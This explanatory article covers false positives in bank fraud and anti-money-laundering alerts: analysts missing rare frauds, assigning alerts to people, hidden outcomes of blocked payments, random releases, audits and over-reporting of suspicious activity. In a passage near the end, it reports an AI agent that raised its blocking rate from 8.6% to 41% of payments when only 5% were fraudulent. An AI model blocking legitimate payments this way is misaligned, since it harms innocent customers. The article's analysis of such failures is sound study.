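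A later study used a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time (Association for Psychological Science, *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*). Detection rose with the logarithm of an item's frequency (*The ultra-rare-item effect*, 2014). Analysts may therefore miss a rare type of fraud even if their queue is full of common types.

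The size of the effect probably doesn't transfer to bank analysts. They can read a file for several minutes, whereas a searcher in the laboratory glances at a picture and presses a button. Some of the laboratory misses are hasty presses, which people correct when they get the chance.

The remedies may transfer better. Wolfe and others tried seven, including having people search in pairs and making them slow down. The only one that helped was to insert bursts of frequent targets and tell people whether they had found them. A bank could do this with old fraud cases. But the bursts also increased false alarms, so the bank would refuse more innocent customers' payments.

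### Assigning cases to people who have limits

If analysts' time is scarce and their accuracy varies, it matters who gets which case. Researchers call this assignment problem learning to defer, and two systems each address a different half of it.

*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) presents DeCCaF, a system for distributing fraud alerts. One model estimates the probability of fraud. Another estimates how likely each analyst is to be right about a given case, and it can be trained on past cases that only one analyst decided. A solver then assigns the whole batch at once to maximise the expected number of correct decisions, weighted by cost, without exceeding any analyst's daily limit.

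They tested it on a million artificial applications for bank accounts, modelled on real ones, with teams of nine simulated analysts. In one scenario, about 18 wrongful rejections were as bad as one missed fraud. With a missed fraud counted as 1, the cost of errors per 100 alerts was:

| Who decides | Cost of errors |
|---|---|
| Software rejects every alert | 4.79 |
| Software model alone | 4.58 |
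| Analysts and model, assigned at random | 4.0 |
| Analysts and model, earlier deferral method | 3.63 |
| Analysts and model, DeCCaF | 3.4 |

DeCCaF cut the cost by an average of 8.4% across six scenarios and clearly beat the alternatives in five of them. In the sixth, where wrongful rejections added very little to the cost, it did no better than random assignment.

The simulated analysts are as accurate on their last case of the day as on their first, so DeCCaF keeps to a workload limit without modelling the fatigue that justifies it. Assigning cases in batches is also difficult when the bank can hold a payment for only half an hour. Alves and colleagues warn that the system may send the hardest cases to the best analyst, whose results will then look worse than everyone else's. They suggest giving each analyst some random cases for a fair comparison.

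*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) presents FALCON, a system that models fatigue by counting how many cases a person has judged in the current session. It learns by trial and error when to send a case to the person and when to decide it alone, within a limit on human work. The simulated person's performance improves during a warm-up, peaks, then declines along an S-shaped curve, and resets at the next session.

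On a standard set of everyday images, FALCON averaged 74.0 for accuracy across different divisions of the work, against 71.0 for the best rival. On three other image sets it led by 0.9 to 1.5 points. Its lead was larger when people tired quickly (4.2 points) than when they stayed sharp (2.4). These tests measured only accuracy on images and did not include rare frauds or unequal costs. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they simulated people's performance and assumed every case is equally tiring.

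They did try one fatigue curve from real radiologists reading mammograms, who correctly recalled 78% of cases at first and 66% after 100 readings, a much gentler decline than in the opening example. If the bank's analysts declined in the same proportion, from 90% to 76%, the lower cut-off would catch about 46 frauds instead of 36, and the bank would be right to use that cut-off.

The case for a higher cut-off therefore depends on how analysts' accuracy changes with workload and time on shift, which each bank has to measure for itself. A bank could slip cases with known outcomes into the queue on busy and quiet days, early and late in the shift, and compare how often analysts get them right.

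### Letting AI close the weakest alerts

Banks can also reduce analysts' workload by letting AI close low-risk alerts. Suppose it closes the 800 extra alerts in the opening example, including 20 real frauds, 10 of which the analysts would have found. The analysts now recognise 90% of the other 40 frauds instead of 50%, or 16 more, so the bank catches six more frauds overall.

If the AI uses only the original score, this is the same as raising the cut-off back to where it was. An AI that investigates each alert could do better by recovering some of the 20. But the best model in the December test of money-laundering investigations passed only 43% of the time, so a bank would have to check that its own system can tell the cases apart.

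A larger problem is that nobody sees the real cases among the closed alerts. Results for the remaining alerts look excellent, with 20% of them real and nearly all of those caught. These figures would stay the same even if criminals changed their methods and the share of real cases among the closed alerts rose from 2.5% to 10%. Victims may report missed fraud, but launderers won't report payments that should have been stopped.

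The bank can fix this by sending people a random sample of the closed alerts. If it samples 40 of the 800 each day, the sample will contain one real case on average, and none on 36% of days. Over 20 days it will have sampled 800 alerts. At the old rate, these would contain about 20 real cases, of which analysts would recognise about 18. At the new rate, they would contain 80, and the bank would almost certainly notice the change.

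Adding the sample barely changes how many real cases the analysts catch. With 240 alerts a day instead of 200, detection falls from 90% to 88% if it declines steadily as before, but the queue contains one more real case, so they still catch about 36. The analysts should not know which alerts come from the sample, or they may assume that those are harmless. A separate team for closed alerts, like the one at the bank in *Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring*, keeps the extra work away from the main analysts. But real cases are rare among the alerts that team reviews, and people tend to miss the most when real cases are rare.

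U.S. Bank's tests below its caps were this kind of sample, but management left the caps in place. A bank should therefore decide in advance which result would lead it to reopen alerts or hire more analysts. In this example, a rate of 2.5% among the closed alerts is close to the break-even point and needs no response. At 10%, reviewing one more alert would add more than four times as many catches as it lost, so the bank should start sending some of the closed alerts back to analysts.

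## How to estimate error rates when blocking hides the outcome

When software closes an alert, the payment goes through and any fraud may later show up in the records, but when it blocks a payment, nobody finds out whether the payment was fraudulent. A thief leaves without the money, and an innocent customer may simply pay another way. *SR-Fraud* (Tan, Ma and Zhang, 2026) describes this asymmetry at the crypto exchange Coinbase. A bank in this position cannot count its false positives or check whether its probabilities are calibrated for the payments it blocks.

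### What blocking does to the next model

Suppose the example bank blocks all 10,890 payments its detector flags in a day, including 900 of the 1,000 frauds. The 989,110 payments that go through contain only 100 frauds, so the base rate in the bank's records is 0.01% instead of 0.1%. If the bank updates its prior from these records, its estimated odds of fraud for every new payment fall to a tenth of what they should be. The agent now estimates a 0.9% chance of fraud for a flagged payment whose true chance is 8.3%. That is just below the 1.0% threshold for a £2,000 payment, so the agent starts releasing payments it was right to block.

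The records also contain the wrong mix of frauds. In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a talk recorded in 2018, Manapat says that the payment company Stripe trained a new fraud model a year after building its first. The new model used the same features, algorithm and amount of data, but performed much worse. Manapat thinks changes in fraudsters' behaviour were too small to explain this. The old model had blocked the frauds that the new one needed to learn from. In an earlier abstract for the talk, Manapat warned that a retrained model will be biased towards the fraud that its predecessor missed.

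*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) proves that a model retrained repeatedly on accepted cases alone can end up arbitrarily far from the correct one, even if nobody changes their behaviour in response to it.

### Late reports and investigators' opinions

Even when a payment goes through, it can take months to learn whether it was fraudulent. The cardholder has to notice the fraud and dispute it, which leads to a chargeback (the card company takes the money back from the merchant). Manapat allows 60 days for this before using a payment for training. *TRIDENT-Seq* (2026) measures reporting delays for payments made in April and May using the labels available on 26 October. Frauds that nobody had reported by then are left out, so the true delays are probably longer.

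A bank that counts its false positives too early will overestimate them. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) gives an extreme example. Of 466 accounts that a detector flagged on an online platform, only 81 were on the list of confirmed frauds, a precision of 17%. The researchers then checked 20 of the other 385. The platform had since deactivated all 20, with case notes that pointed to payment fraud. Extrapolating from this sample, they put precision at 87% or more.

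That estimate assumes the platform was right to deactivate those accounts. A label from an investigator or an earlier system is an opinion, and a model trained on such labels learns to repeat their mistakes. A "not fraud" label can be even less reliable. *Fraud Detection via Bayesian Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Gaussian Processes and Multilayer Networks* (2026) treats an audit label of zero as "not confirmed", because the auditors may have missed the fraud or never looked. Its method estimates the share of frauds that go unrecorded, but assumes this share is the same for every kind of case, which is false if auditors look mainly at cases with high scores.

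AI agents can have the same problem. In one task in *Argo-Bench* (2026), a set of simulated business problems, an agent had to find couriers who stole orders. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra labeled earlier couriers as thieves if the risk engine had deactivated them or the fraud desk had confirmed a theft. Its model scored 0.932 (1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is guessing), but this measured agreement with those past decisions. The agent called the labels proxies in its note. The prompt had recommended these labels, so this is weak evidence about what the agent would choose unprompted, but a high score against past decisions could easily mislead a bank too.

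### Releasing a few payments at random

The most direct way to estimate error rates is to let through a small random share of the payments the system would have blocked. Suppose 1,000 payments score above the cut-off, and the bank releases a random 5%, or 50 payments, and waits for fraud reports. If 10 of the 50 prove fraudulent, the estimated precision is 20%, which means the 1,000 payments contained about 200 frauds and 800 innocent payments. If victims also report 50 frauds among the payments below the cut-off, the estimated recall is 200 / 250 = 80%.

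Fifty payments is a small sample, and the 95% confidence interval for precision runs from about 11% to 33%. After 20 days with the same results, it would narrow to between 18% and 23%.

Manapat's talk starts with this 5% release. Stripe trained new models only on payments that had gone through, but gave each randomly released payment a weight of 20, so that it also represented the 19 similar ones that stayed blocked. In a refined version, the probability of release falls as the score rises, and each released payment's weight is one divided by its probability of release. A payment with the highest score is almost certainly fraudulent, so the company loses a lot of money and learns little from releasing it. Manapat suggests treating the releases as a budget, such as $10,000 of fraud a month that the company accepts to measure its model.

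Suppose the bank releases 10% of the 400 payments nearest the cut-off and 1% of the other 600. That is 40 payments with a weight of 10 each and six with a weight of 100 each. If two in each group are fraudulent, the estimate is 20 + 200 = 220 frauds, or a precision of 22%. The bank has let through four frauds instead of about ten. But one more fraud among the six would raise the estimate to 32%. Stripe's measurements jumped for this reason whenever a payment with a very large weight entered or left the 90-day window.

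The bank can use the same releases to test a different cut-off. Among the 400 payments nearest the cut-off, an estimated 5% are fraudulent, so letting them all through would spare 380 innocent customers and miss 20 frauds. The bank should keep blocking them if they are £2,000 payments, for which the threshold is 1.0%, but release them if they are £50 payments, for which it is 28.6%.

Fraudsters often retry a declined card, so the attempts are not independent. Manapat therefore recommends releasing or blocking a whole checkout session. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) suggests favouring releases where the expected cost is low or the model is unsure. But every kind of payment needs some chance of release, because a bank that never releases payments above £1,000 cannot learn how often it is wrong to block them.

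### When the bank should not release payments

Random release can be expensive. If the payments in the first example average £2,000, the ten frauds cost £20,000 in a day, while sparing 40 innocent customers a £20 harm each saves only £800. For small card payments that the bank refunds in full, the information may be worth the price. Letting someone send their savings to a scammer is much harder to justify, because a refund doesn't undo all the harm and the victim never agreed to take part in a test. A British bank also cannot knowingly let suspected criminal money through to improve its statistics unless the National Crime Agency consents. In *Virtual Control Group*, a paper from Meta, Tocker (2022) says that product or regulatory constraints often rule out such control groups.

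A bank can still randomise which cases it investigates. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) finds that insurers who investigate only the most suspicious claims can learn the wrong characteristics of fraud. It recommends choosing claims at random, with probability proportional to their estimated chance of fraud. Investigators' findings are still opinions, but the insurer can correct for the bias in how the claims were sampled.

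#### Holds with verification

Holding a payment for verification can reveal outcomes while still leaving a chance to stop fraud. *Doing good by fighting fraud* (2021) reports a three-month trial in which an app flagged 12,474 payments and asked the customers to verify their payment method. The check passed 7,612 payments, of which only 12 led to chargebacks, and blocked the other 4,862. If victims reported every fraud, at least 7,600 of the flagged payments were legitimate, so the precision of the original flag was at most 39%. It could be far lower, because nobody knows how many of the blocked payments came from honest customers who failed the check.

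Of the 7,612 payments that the check passed, 12 (0.16%) were fraudulent. The paper calls this a false negative rate, but that term means the share of all frauds that the check missed. If only 100 of the blocked payments were fraudulent, the check missed 12 of 112 frauds, or 11%.

The bias also depends on the type of fraud. Honest customers who give up during a check look like fraudsters, which makes precision seem higher than it is. When a scam victim confirms the payment, the victim looks like an innocent customer, so precision seems lower than it is until the victim reports the scam.

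#### Customer appeals

A successful appeal is good evidence of a wrongful block, but the number of appeals is a poor measure of how many blocks were wrong. Suppose 800 of 1,000 blocked payments are innocent, and 100 of those customers appeal and win. If the bank treats every other block as correct, it will estimate a precision of 90% when the true figure is 20%. Customers are less likely to appeal if the payment is small, if they can pay another way or if nobody tells them why it failed. Some scam victims will also appeal because they still believe the scammer.

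The bank can reduce this bias by contacting a random sample of the people it blocked, rather than waiting for complaints. Some will not answer, but the bank can count them. Even without a sample, a sudden rise in appeals may be the first sign that a new rule is stopping legitimate payments.

#### Trial runs

In a trial run, the new system scores payments without acting on them, and the bank later compares the scores with what happened. Similarly, when a business writes its own blocking rule, Stripe searches past payments for matches and summarises how they turned out.

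Such a trial works well for a bank's first detector. When the bank tests a later one, the existing system will already have blocked many of the payments that the new system would flag, so the trial measures only what the new system adds. A trial also can't show how fraudsters will react once the new system starts blocking their payments, so it will probably overestimate how much fraud the system will catch.

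#### Statistical estimates

Tocker's alternative needs no releases. It predicts the chance of fraud for each blocked payment and finds payments with similar predictions that went through. The fraud rate among those matches is the estimate for the blocked group. On the public card data from 2013, with 100 payments that a mock policy would have blocked, the best version was wrong by 3.3 percentage points on average. But the mock policy used only four features chosen at random, which probably left plenty of similar payments unblocked. If a real policy blocks everything above a certain score, there may be no close matches. In simulations where the prediction model had the wrong form, the 95% confidence intervals for most of the methods contained the true value only about three-quarters of the time.

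*Dual-Stream LLM-Guided Reward Design for Reject-Inference-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses scores from newer models to infer the outcomes of payments that an older system blocked. On average, the precision of its blocking policy, weighted by payment value, was 3.4 points higher than that of a similar policy trained only on approved payments. So blocked payments contain useful information, but the paper warns against treating the inferred outcomes as true labels because the newer models may miss whatever led to the original block.

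### How often banks wrongly stop payments

*Solving the "false positives" problem in fraud prediction*, by Wedge, Kanter and colleagues (2017), is still one of the more detailed public comparisons of fraud detection systems. They tested a new model on 1.85 million past card payments from the Spanish bank BBVA. With the cut-off set to catch at least 89% of frauds, the new model had a precision of 41%, compared with 11.7% for BBVA's existing system.

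| | False positives | Missed frauds | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBVA's existing system | 289,124 | 4,741 | €444,560 |
| New model, first cut-off | 53,592 | 5,247 | €678,283 |
| New model, adjusted for payment amounts | 133,254 | 4,729 | €255,066 |

The new model at first cost more than the old one because the frauds it missed were larger. Wedge and colleagues then multiplied each payment's fraud probability by its amount and chose a new cut-off. This version had 54% fewer false positives than BBVA's system, but its precision was only about 22%, compared with 41% for the first version.

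All the test payments came from cards that had suffered fraud. About 2.3% of these payments were fraudulent, compared with roughly 0.01% of the 904 million payments in the full dataset, so precision across all of BBVA's cards would have been far lower. Also, the false positives are payments whose past scores were above a cut-off, and BBVA did not necessarily decline them.

Wedge and colleagues, citing a 2015 report by the research firm Javelin, say that about one customer in six had a valid payment declined in a year. Digital Transactions' *Lost Sales From Unfounded Rejections Dwarfs Actual Fraud Losses, Report Says* gives Javelin's count as 33 million American adults, or 15% of cardholders, and compares $118 billion in lost sales with $9 billion in card fraud. That comparison overstates the harm, because a customer who pays with another card loses far less than the value of the purchase.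 For 2017, Javelin put the share of consumers who had a valid payment declined at 6.7%.

Good official figures on wrongful declines are hard to find. Central banks count frauds that went through, which is easier. In February 2026, Singapore's deputy prime minister, who also chairs its central bank, told parliament that "a substantial number of flagged transactions are ultimately legitimate", but gave no number (Gan, 2026, *Written Reply To Singapore Parliamentary Questions On The Shared Responsibility Framework*). Singapore's banks must block or hold payments that rapidly drain an account. They apply this only to accounts with at least S$50,000, partly because a lower limit could cause too many false alerts (ABS, 2025, *FAQs On Banks' Enhanced Fraud Surveillance Safeguards Against Rapid Account Draining*).

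Two recent American surveys come closest to a current figure for wrongful declines, though neither separates them from correct ones. In October 2025, Javelin surveyed 5,000 consumers, and 20% said they had had a card payment declined for suspected fraud in the previous 12 months, according to American Banker's *Payment fraud continues to vex consumers and banks*. Of those, 70% thought such declines were necessary. A J.D. Power survey of 40,197 people, reported by Payments Dive, also found that a fifth had had a debit card declined over fraud in the past year. If people remembered accurately and knew why each payment failed, about a fifth is an upper limit on the share who had a wrongful decline.

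In Britain, the number of alerts also limits how many false alarms there can be. UK Finance's *Roundtable UKF paper on risk based approach to sending payments*, an undated industry paper, says banks generate alerts on 0.04% to 0.2% of payments. At most 2,000 innocent payments in a million could then set off an alert, compared with 9,990 for the example detector. But if Britain's fraud rate were the European 0.002% for credit transfers, even a detector that caught every fraud would have a precision of 1% to 5%.

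### Why a cut-off goes out of date

A bank's measured error rates describe a past period. As fraud changes, the same score corresponds to a different probability of fraud, so the score cut-off goes out of date even if the action threshold stays the same.

Base rates can move in opposite directions in nearby countries. DNB's *More fraud in payments in 2025* (2026) reports that the number of fraudulent payments rose by 30% in the Netherlands. The *Rapport annuel 2025* (2026) from OSMP, the French central bank's payment-security observatory, reports a 7.6% fall in France. A 30% rise in the odds of fraud would raise a 1.0% probability to 1.3%, which would change few decisions.

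Fraud rates can also move in opposite directions for different kinds of payment. In France the fraud rate by value fell from 0.155% to 0.124% for online card payments but rose from 0.271% to 0.322% for card payments by phone or post. The second rate rose because legitimate payments fell faster than fraud. After new restrictions, the total value of phone and postal payments fell by 21%, while fraud fell by 7%.

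Adaptation is harder to correct for because it changes what fraud looks like. Europe's strong customer authentication rules, which require extra proof of identity, still work against the frauds they were designed to stop. But ECB (2025) reports a rise in fraud that manipulates payers, who can pass those checks themselves. In France, such fraud's share of total losses doubled in four years to just over 40%.

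Change can also be sudden. In the Coinbase data that Tan and colleagues used, weekly fraud cases jumped from 90 to 235, and 206 of the 235 came from one coordinated attack. Most kinds of payment were no riskier than before, so it would have been wrong to raise the estimated probability of fraud for every payment. Over the nine weeks, a conventional model that Tan and colleagues retrained periodically had precision and recall about 4 percentage points higher than one they didn't retrain. The share of the attack's frauds it caught was 9 points higher. An AI agent that compared each payment with the customer's recent history caught a share 38 points higher than the model that wasn't retrained, without having seen any labelled examples of the attack.

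### When to reset it

Deng (2026) proves in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* that past audits cannot guarantee today's error rate unless the bank assumes a limit on how fast that rate can change. Today's blocked payments have no outcomes yet, so the records would look the same whether all of those payments were fraudulent or none were.

Deng's procedure makes that assumption explicit. Suppose the bank allows software to block payments above a very high score only while at most 20% of them are innocent. It audits 400 at random and finds 48 innocent, or 12%, which makes it 95% confident that the true rate was no more than 15%. It also assumes that the rate could worsen by one percentage point a week. When the evidence is four weeks old on average, the upper estimate is 19% and the software can continue. At six weeks it is 21%, so the payments go back to analysts until the bank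 has newer audits. (Deng's own calculation is more cautious, because it allows for repeated checks and for testing several cut-offs.)

Audits take up analyst time that automation should save. Deng simulated audits on three public datasets, assuming no change over time. The software could handle 84%, 67% and 81% of cases, but people still had to review 24%, 46% and 43% because they also audited some automated decisions. Too few audits delayed automation, while too many added more work than they saved.

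Random releases are slow to reveal a drop in precision. If precision falls from 20% to 15%, releasing 50 payments a day will let through about 150 frauds in 20 days instead of 200, a clear difference. But if the bank waits 60 days for reports, it will learn about the fall 80 days after it began. It also needs faster signals, such as the number of flags, the results of holds and the rate of appeals. These are too biased to set a new cut-off, but a sharp change in any of them is a good reason to send more cases to analysts and audit a new sample.

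The right correction depends on what has changed. Bayes' rule can correct for a new base rate, but new methods of fraud require new labelled cases. If frauds have become larger, the action threshold may have to fall. Central Bank of Ireland's *Payment fraud increases by 27% to reach €179 million in 2025* (2026) reports that the number of frauds barely rose that year, so the average loss grew by about a quarter. A bank that sets thresholds by payment amount has allowed for this, but one that uses a single threshold based on an average loss of £2,000 should lower it from 1.0% to 0.8%.

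Stripe's *Risk setting and risk controls* describes blocking thresholds that adjust automatically to a business's tolerance for fraud. Automatic updates can go wrong, however. When Tan and colleagues let an agent based on GPT-5.4 write free-text notes about past outcomes and use them in later decisions, the share of payments it blocked rose from 8.6% to 41%, in a sample where 5% were fraudulent. Hidden outcomes may partly explain the increase, since an agent that sees its missed frauds but not its wrongful blocks will tend to become stricter. The researchers' own system, which let the model propose new rules but adopted only those that passed a statistical test on past outcomes, blocked 6.4%.

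## What anti-money-laundering alerts show about false positives

Unlike fraud, money laundering rarely has a victim who will ring the bank. Redhead (2021), in *The Future of Transaction Monitoring*, the paper on Swift's website mentioned earlier, quotes a specialist as saying that "launderers don't leave a calling card". Banks therefore judge these alerts by whether an analyst files a report and whether the police follow it up, though neither establishes whether the customer was laundering money.

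### From alert to police database

Suppose a restaurant owner pays in $9,000 in cash on three days running. She may be illegally splitting a larger sum to stay below the $10,000 limit for automatic reports. Or she may have had three good evenings. GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2024), a report by the US Congress's audit office, sets out the steps that follow:

- A rule in the bank's software raises an alert.
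- An analyst reviews the alert and closes it if the deposits fit what the bank knows about the restaurant.
- If they don't fit, the bank investigates further. It may ask other banks for information, but some reply late or never.
- The bank decides whether to file a SAR, generally within 30 days of detecting the activity.
- The SAR goes into a FinCEN database that police and other agencies can search. The bank keeps watching the account and files again if the activity continues.

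The legal test for filing is broad. For most institutions it applies to transactions of $5,000 or more. A bank must file if it has reason to suspect that the money comes from crime or that the customer is evading the reporting rules. It must also file if the transaction is out of character for the customer and the bank knows of no reasonable explanation. An unexplained anomaly can therefore be enough, even if the bank thinks crime is unlikely. As a result, many reports will concern innocent people even when every bank applies the test correctly.

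### From 16 million alerts to a few thousand inquiries

*Getting to Effectiveness*, a survey of 19 large American banks by their trade association, the Bank Policy Institute, has the most useful public figures on the whole path from alert to police inquiry. In 2017 these banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed over 640,000 suspicious activity reports (SARs). Among the banks that track police inquiries, a median of 4% of SARs led to one.

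| Stage | Number in 2017 | Share of previous stage | Share of alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts reviewed | about 16 million | | 100% |
| SARs filed | over 640,000 | 4% | 4% |
| SARs followed up, if 4% held at every bank | about 25,600 | 4% | 0.16% |

On these figures, one alert in 625 leads to a police inquiry. This estimate is rough because 4% is the rate at the median bank, not the rate for all SARs combined, and banks that don't record inquiries may have a different rate. A SAR can also cover several alerts, or be prompted by a member of staff instead of an alert.

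Inquiries are also a poor measure of usefulness. Police can read a SAR in the database and use it without contacting the bank, in which case the 4% is too low. They may also make an inquiry and find nothing wrong, so 0.16% isn't an estimate of how many alerts are real.

The survey suggests that analysts' judgment makes reports more likely to lead to inquiries. The banks also filed 5.2 million automatic reports of large cash transactions, of which an average of 0.44% led to inquiries. The median rate for SARs was about nine times as high, although comparing a median with an average is imprecise.

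### Where the 90% to 95% figure comes from

The white paper *Detecting Financial Crimes*, quoted at the start, put false positives at 90% to 95% of alerts. Redhead found a range of 70% to 95% in reports by four consultancies (EY, PwC, Bain and McKinsey), the oldest from 2010. Redhead also interviewed 63 people, mostly in banking, technology, regulation and law enforcement, who most often quoted a range of 80% to 90%. The familiar figure therefore comes largely from surveys and practitioners' estimates, some from firms that advise banks on reducing alerts, and nobody has checked a large sample of alerts to establish how many were actually false.

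The figure is still probably about right as the share of alerts that don't lead to a suspicious activity report (SAR). In the 2017 survey, there were 25 alerts for every SAR, which would put that share at 96% if each SAR came from one alert. But this isn't the same as the share of false positives, which Redhead defines as alerts that investigators consider neither unusual nor suspicious. An analyst who finds a customer's behaviour odd may refer the case to the team that checks customers' backgrounds without filing a SAR, and that alert would not be a false positive by Redhead's definition.

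An average also hides big differences between types of alert. Redhead gives these estimates, the first four from EY and the last from interviews:

| Source of the alert | Share that ends in a report |
|---|---|
| Software monitoring capital markets | 0.2% |
| Software monitoring wealth management | 1% |
| Software monitoring corporate banking | 5% |
| Software monitoring retail banking | 14% |
| Staff who notice something odd | 50–60% |

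Staff referrals are much less likely than software alerts to be false, because staff check whether activity makes sense before they report it. But staff can't report what they never see, and no one knows how much they miss that way. If a bank replaced its software with staff referrals, a far smaller share of its alerts would be false, but it might catch fewer launderers.

Redhead's interviewees thought machine learning could cut false positives by 40% to 50%. Even if it removed half of the false alerts and none of the real ones, a system where 95% of alerts are false would still have about 90% false alerts.

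### What a cleared alert proves

When an analyst clears an alert, the bank records a false positive, even though the analyst has only decided that the evidence is too weak to report. A launderer may move money through five banks, each of which sees one ordinary-looking payment, and privacy laws often stop the banks from sharing what they know.

Suppose analysts report 40 of 1,000 alerts and clear the other 960. If 5% of the cleared alerts are money laundering, the analysts have missed 48 cases. Even if all 40 reports are correct, they have caught only 45% of the 88 real cases among the alerts. The true false-alert share in that case is 91%, close to the recorded 96%. A bank can therefore know its false-alert share fairly well and still have almost no idea how much laundering it misses.

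Feedback from the police would help banks to find such cases, and financial institutions asked for more of it in all seven of GAO's group interviews. In two of those interviews, institutions said examiners wanted them to run old and new monitoring systems side by side, to show that the new one detects the same activity. Such supervision can preserve old mistakes, because it is hard to reduce false alarms while still finding everything the old system found. The Wolfsberg Group, an association of 12 global banks, criticises the similar expectation that a new system must catch every case that ever led to a SAR.

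### The case for reporting on weak suspicion

A suspicious activity report (SAR) does much less immediate harm to innocent customers than holding or closing their accounts. It is confidential, and most reports probably change nothing for the person named. If a weak report does little harm and sometimes helps catch a serious criminal, a low probability of wrongdoing should be enough to justify filing it.

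According to official figures, investigators use these reports heavily. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* reports that institutions filed 4.8 million SARs in the year to September 2025, up from 4.3 million three years earlier. Agencies searched FinCEN's data, which includes other kinds of report, 63.9 million times. The FBI arrested 5,957 people whom it linked to reports in the data.

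The most informative figures come from the criminal investigators of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency. Of the investigations they opened that year, 11.7% originated in a filing of some kind. SARs accounted for 89.3% of these, or about 10.4% of all new investigations. About 71% of suspects had a SAR against them, whether or not it started the case. The share in the general population is far lower, since 4.8 million reports naming one person each would cover under 2% of American adults in a year. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because reports accumulate over many years and a police inquiry can itself prompt a bank to file. Even so, people named in SARs do seem more likely than others to be people whom investigators have reason to look at.

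Reports can also become useful later. A SAR about the restaurant owner may be of no use until the police arrest her supplier two years after it was filed. According to Redhead, Europol found in 2017 that only 10% of the reports European financial-intelligence units received were likely to have immediate investigative value, and that the units kept most of the rest for later use.

### What the critics say

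In *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, Anthony (2026) reads the same figures as proof of failure. FinCEN gave only percentages, so Anthony estimated the 275 by assuming that the tax investigators had opened 2,631 cases, the average for earlier years, and applying the 10.4% to that number.

The comparison in the title understates how often SARs start tax investigations. It sets the 275 investigations that began with a SAR against 28.7 million filings, but 21.5 million of those were automatic cash reports. Anthony also mistakes the 11.7% for the share started by SARs alone. Counting only SARs gives one tax investigation for every 17,500 reports. This figure covers only one agency, and FinCEN did not publish how many FBI investigations began with a report.

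The usual argument for making banks report customers is that the crime would otherwise go unnoticed. Anthony's stronger point is that if most reports help only after the police already have a suspect, the police could get a warrant for that person's records instead. Investigators would still need to know which banks to ask, but FinCEN can already find out. In fiscal 2025 it sent financial institutions 1,065 requests about 6,883 people and organisations suspected of terrorism or money laundering, and received 64,259 matches. This is evidence that a search can start from a suspect instead of from millions of reports, though such a search wouldn't reveal a launderer whom nobody suspects yet.

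The number of searches is also weak evidence of value. About 96% of them came from federal agencies with direct access to the data, and the count includes searches that found nothing. FinCEN also reports that 91% of about 1,400 survey respondents found the data valuable, but it warns that a low response rate may make the results less useful. GAO found that only 2% to 10% of the people invited answered the 2018–2022 surveys, and that FinCEN had not checked whether those who replied were typical. People who use the data often are probably more likely to reply.

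In the same survey, 86% of respondents said the data had been used to open a new investigation or examination. This figure and the 11.7% can both be true, though Anthony thinks they conflict. An investigator who opens ten cases, one of them because of a SAR, counts toward the 86% even though SARs started only a tenth of those cases.

A bank's report also harms the customer if she is innocent. FinCEN lets 464 agencies search the data, and she can't correct a report that she doesn't know about. Banks once reported Bob Dole, the former US Senate leader and presidential candidate, on a false suspicion of money laundering. If each report does even a few dollars' worth of harm to the person named, 4.8 million reports a year do millions of dollars' worth.

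### How fines can make reports useless

The Dole example comes from *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006), which presents a mathematical model of why banks report too much. In the model, a bank checks a transaction and gets a signal that is either suspicious or not. It can then file a report, which doesn't include how strong the suspicion was. The government decides how hard to investigate based on whether the bank filed a report. It fines the bank if it proves that an unreported transaction was laundering, but there is no fine for reporting an innocent customer.

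The bank therefore files when the fine it expects to avoid is greater than the cost of filing:

p × d × F > c

The bank files a report when p, the probability of laundering given its signal, exceeds c / (dF), where c is the cost of filing, d is the chance that the government uncovers an unreported case and F is the fine. A higher fine therefore lowers the bank's threshold for reporting.

If ten of 1,000 transactions are laundering and a bank's checks classify 90% of each kind correctly, the checks mark nine of the ten laundering transactions as suspicious, along with 99 innocent ones. A transaction marked suspicious then has an 8.3% chance of being laundering, and an unmarked one has a 0.11% chance. The example also assumes that filing a report costs $100 and that the government uncovers 5% of unreported cases.

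| Fine per missed case | Bank's threshold | What the bank reports | Share of reports that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 20% | Nothing | |
| $100,000 | 2% | The 108 suspicious transactions | 8.3% |
| $2 million | 0.1% | All 1,000 transactions | 1% |

With the $2 million fine, recall is perfect, but the reports don't help the police find launderers because a reported transaction is no more likely to be laundering than an average one. If the police have time to investigate 108 cases, they will find nine launderers under the middle fine and about one under the highest. In Takáts's model, prosecutions fall back to the level they would be at without any reports, and the bank still pays for its checks and filings.

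Fines should fall when laundering becomes more harmful, because the government then investigates harder, which raises d. The bank responds to the product of d and the fine, F, so F has to fall to keep the bank's threshold where it was.

Takáts suggests lower fines, a fine-free period for banks that report well, or a fee for each report. With the $2 million fine, a $4,900 fee would raise the cost of a report to $5,000 and the bank's threshold to 5%, so the bank would again report only the suspicious transactions. The government could return the fees to the banking industry as a whole, since their purpose is to discourage useless reports rather than to raise money.

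Automation, by contrast, can lower the threshold for reporting. Takáts warned that technology could encourage excessive reporting by making reports cheaper. If software that drafts reports cuts the cost from $100 to $5, the threshold under the $100,000 fine drops from 2% to 0.1%, and the bank starts to report everything. An AI agent could therefore make the reports useless even if the law and the accuracy of the bank's checks stayed the same.

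#### Does this happen in practice?

Takáts's own evidence is suggestive at best. Reports by American banks grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000 and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. FinCEN's fines for failing to report rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. Prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined. The model predicts this pattern, but the evidence lacks a comparison group, and prosecutors may also have had other priorities after the attacks of September 2001.

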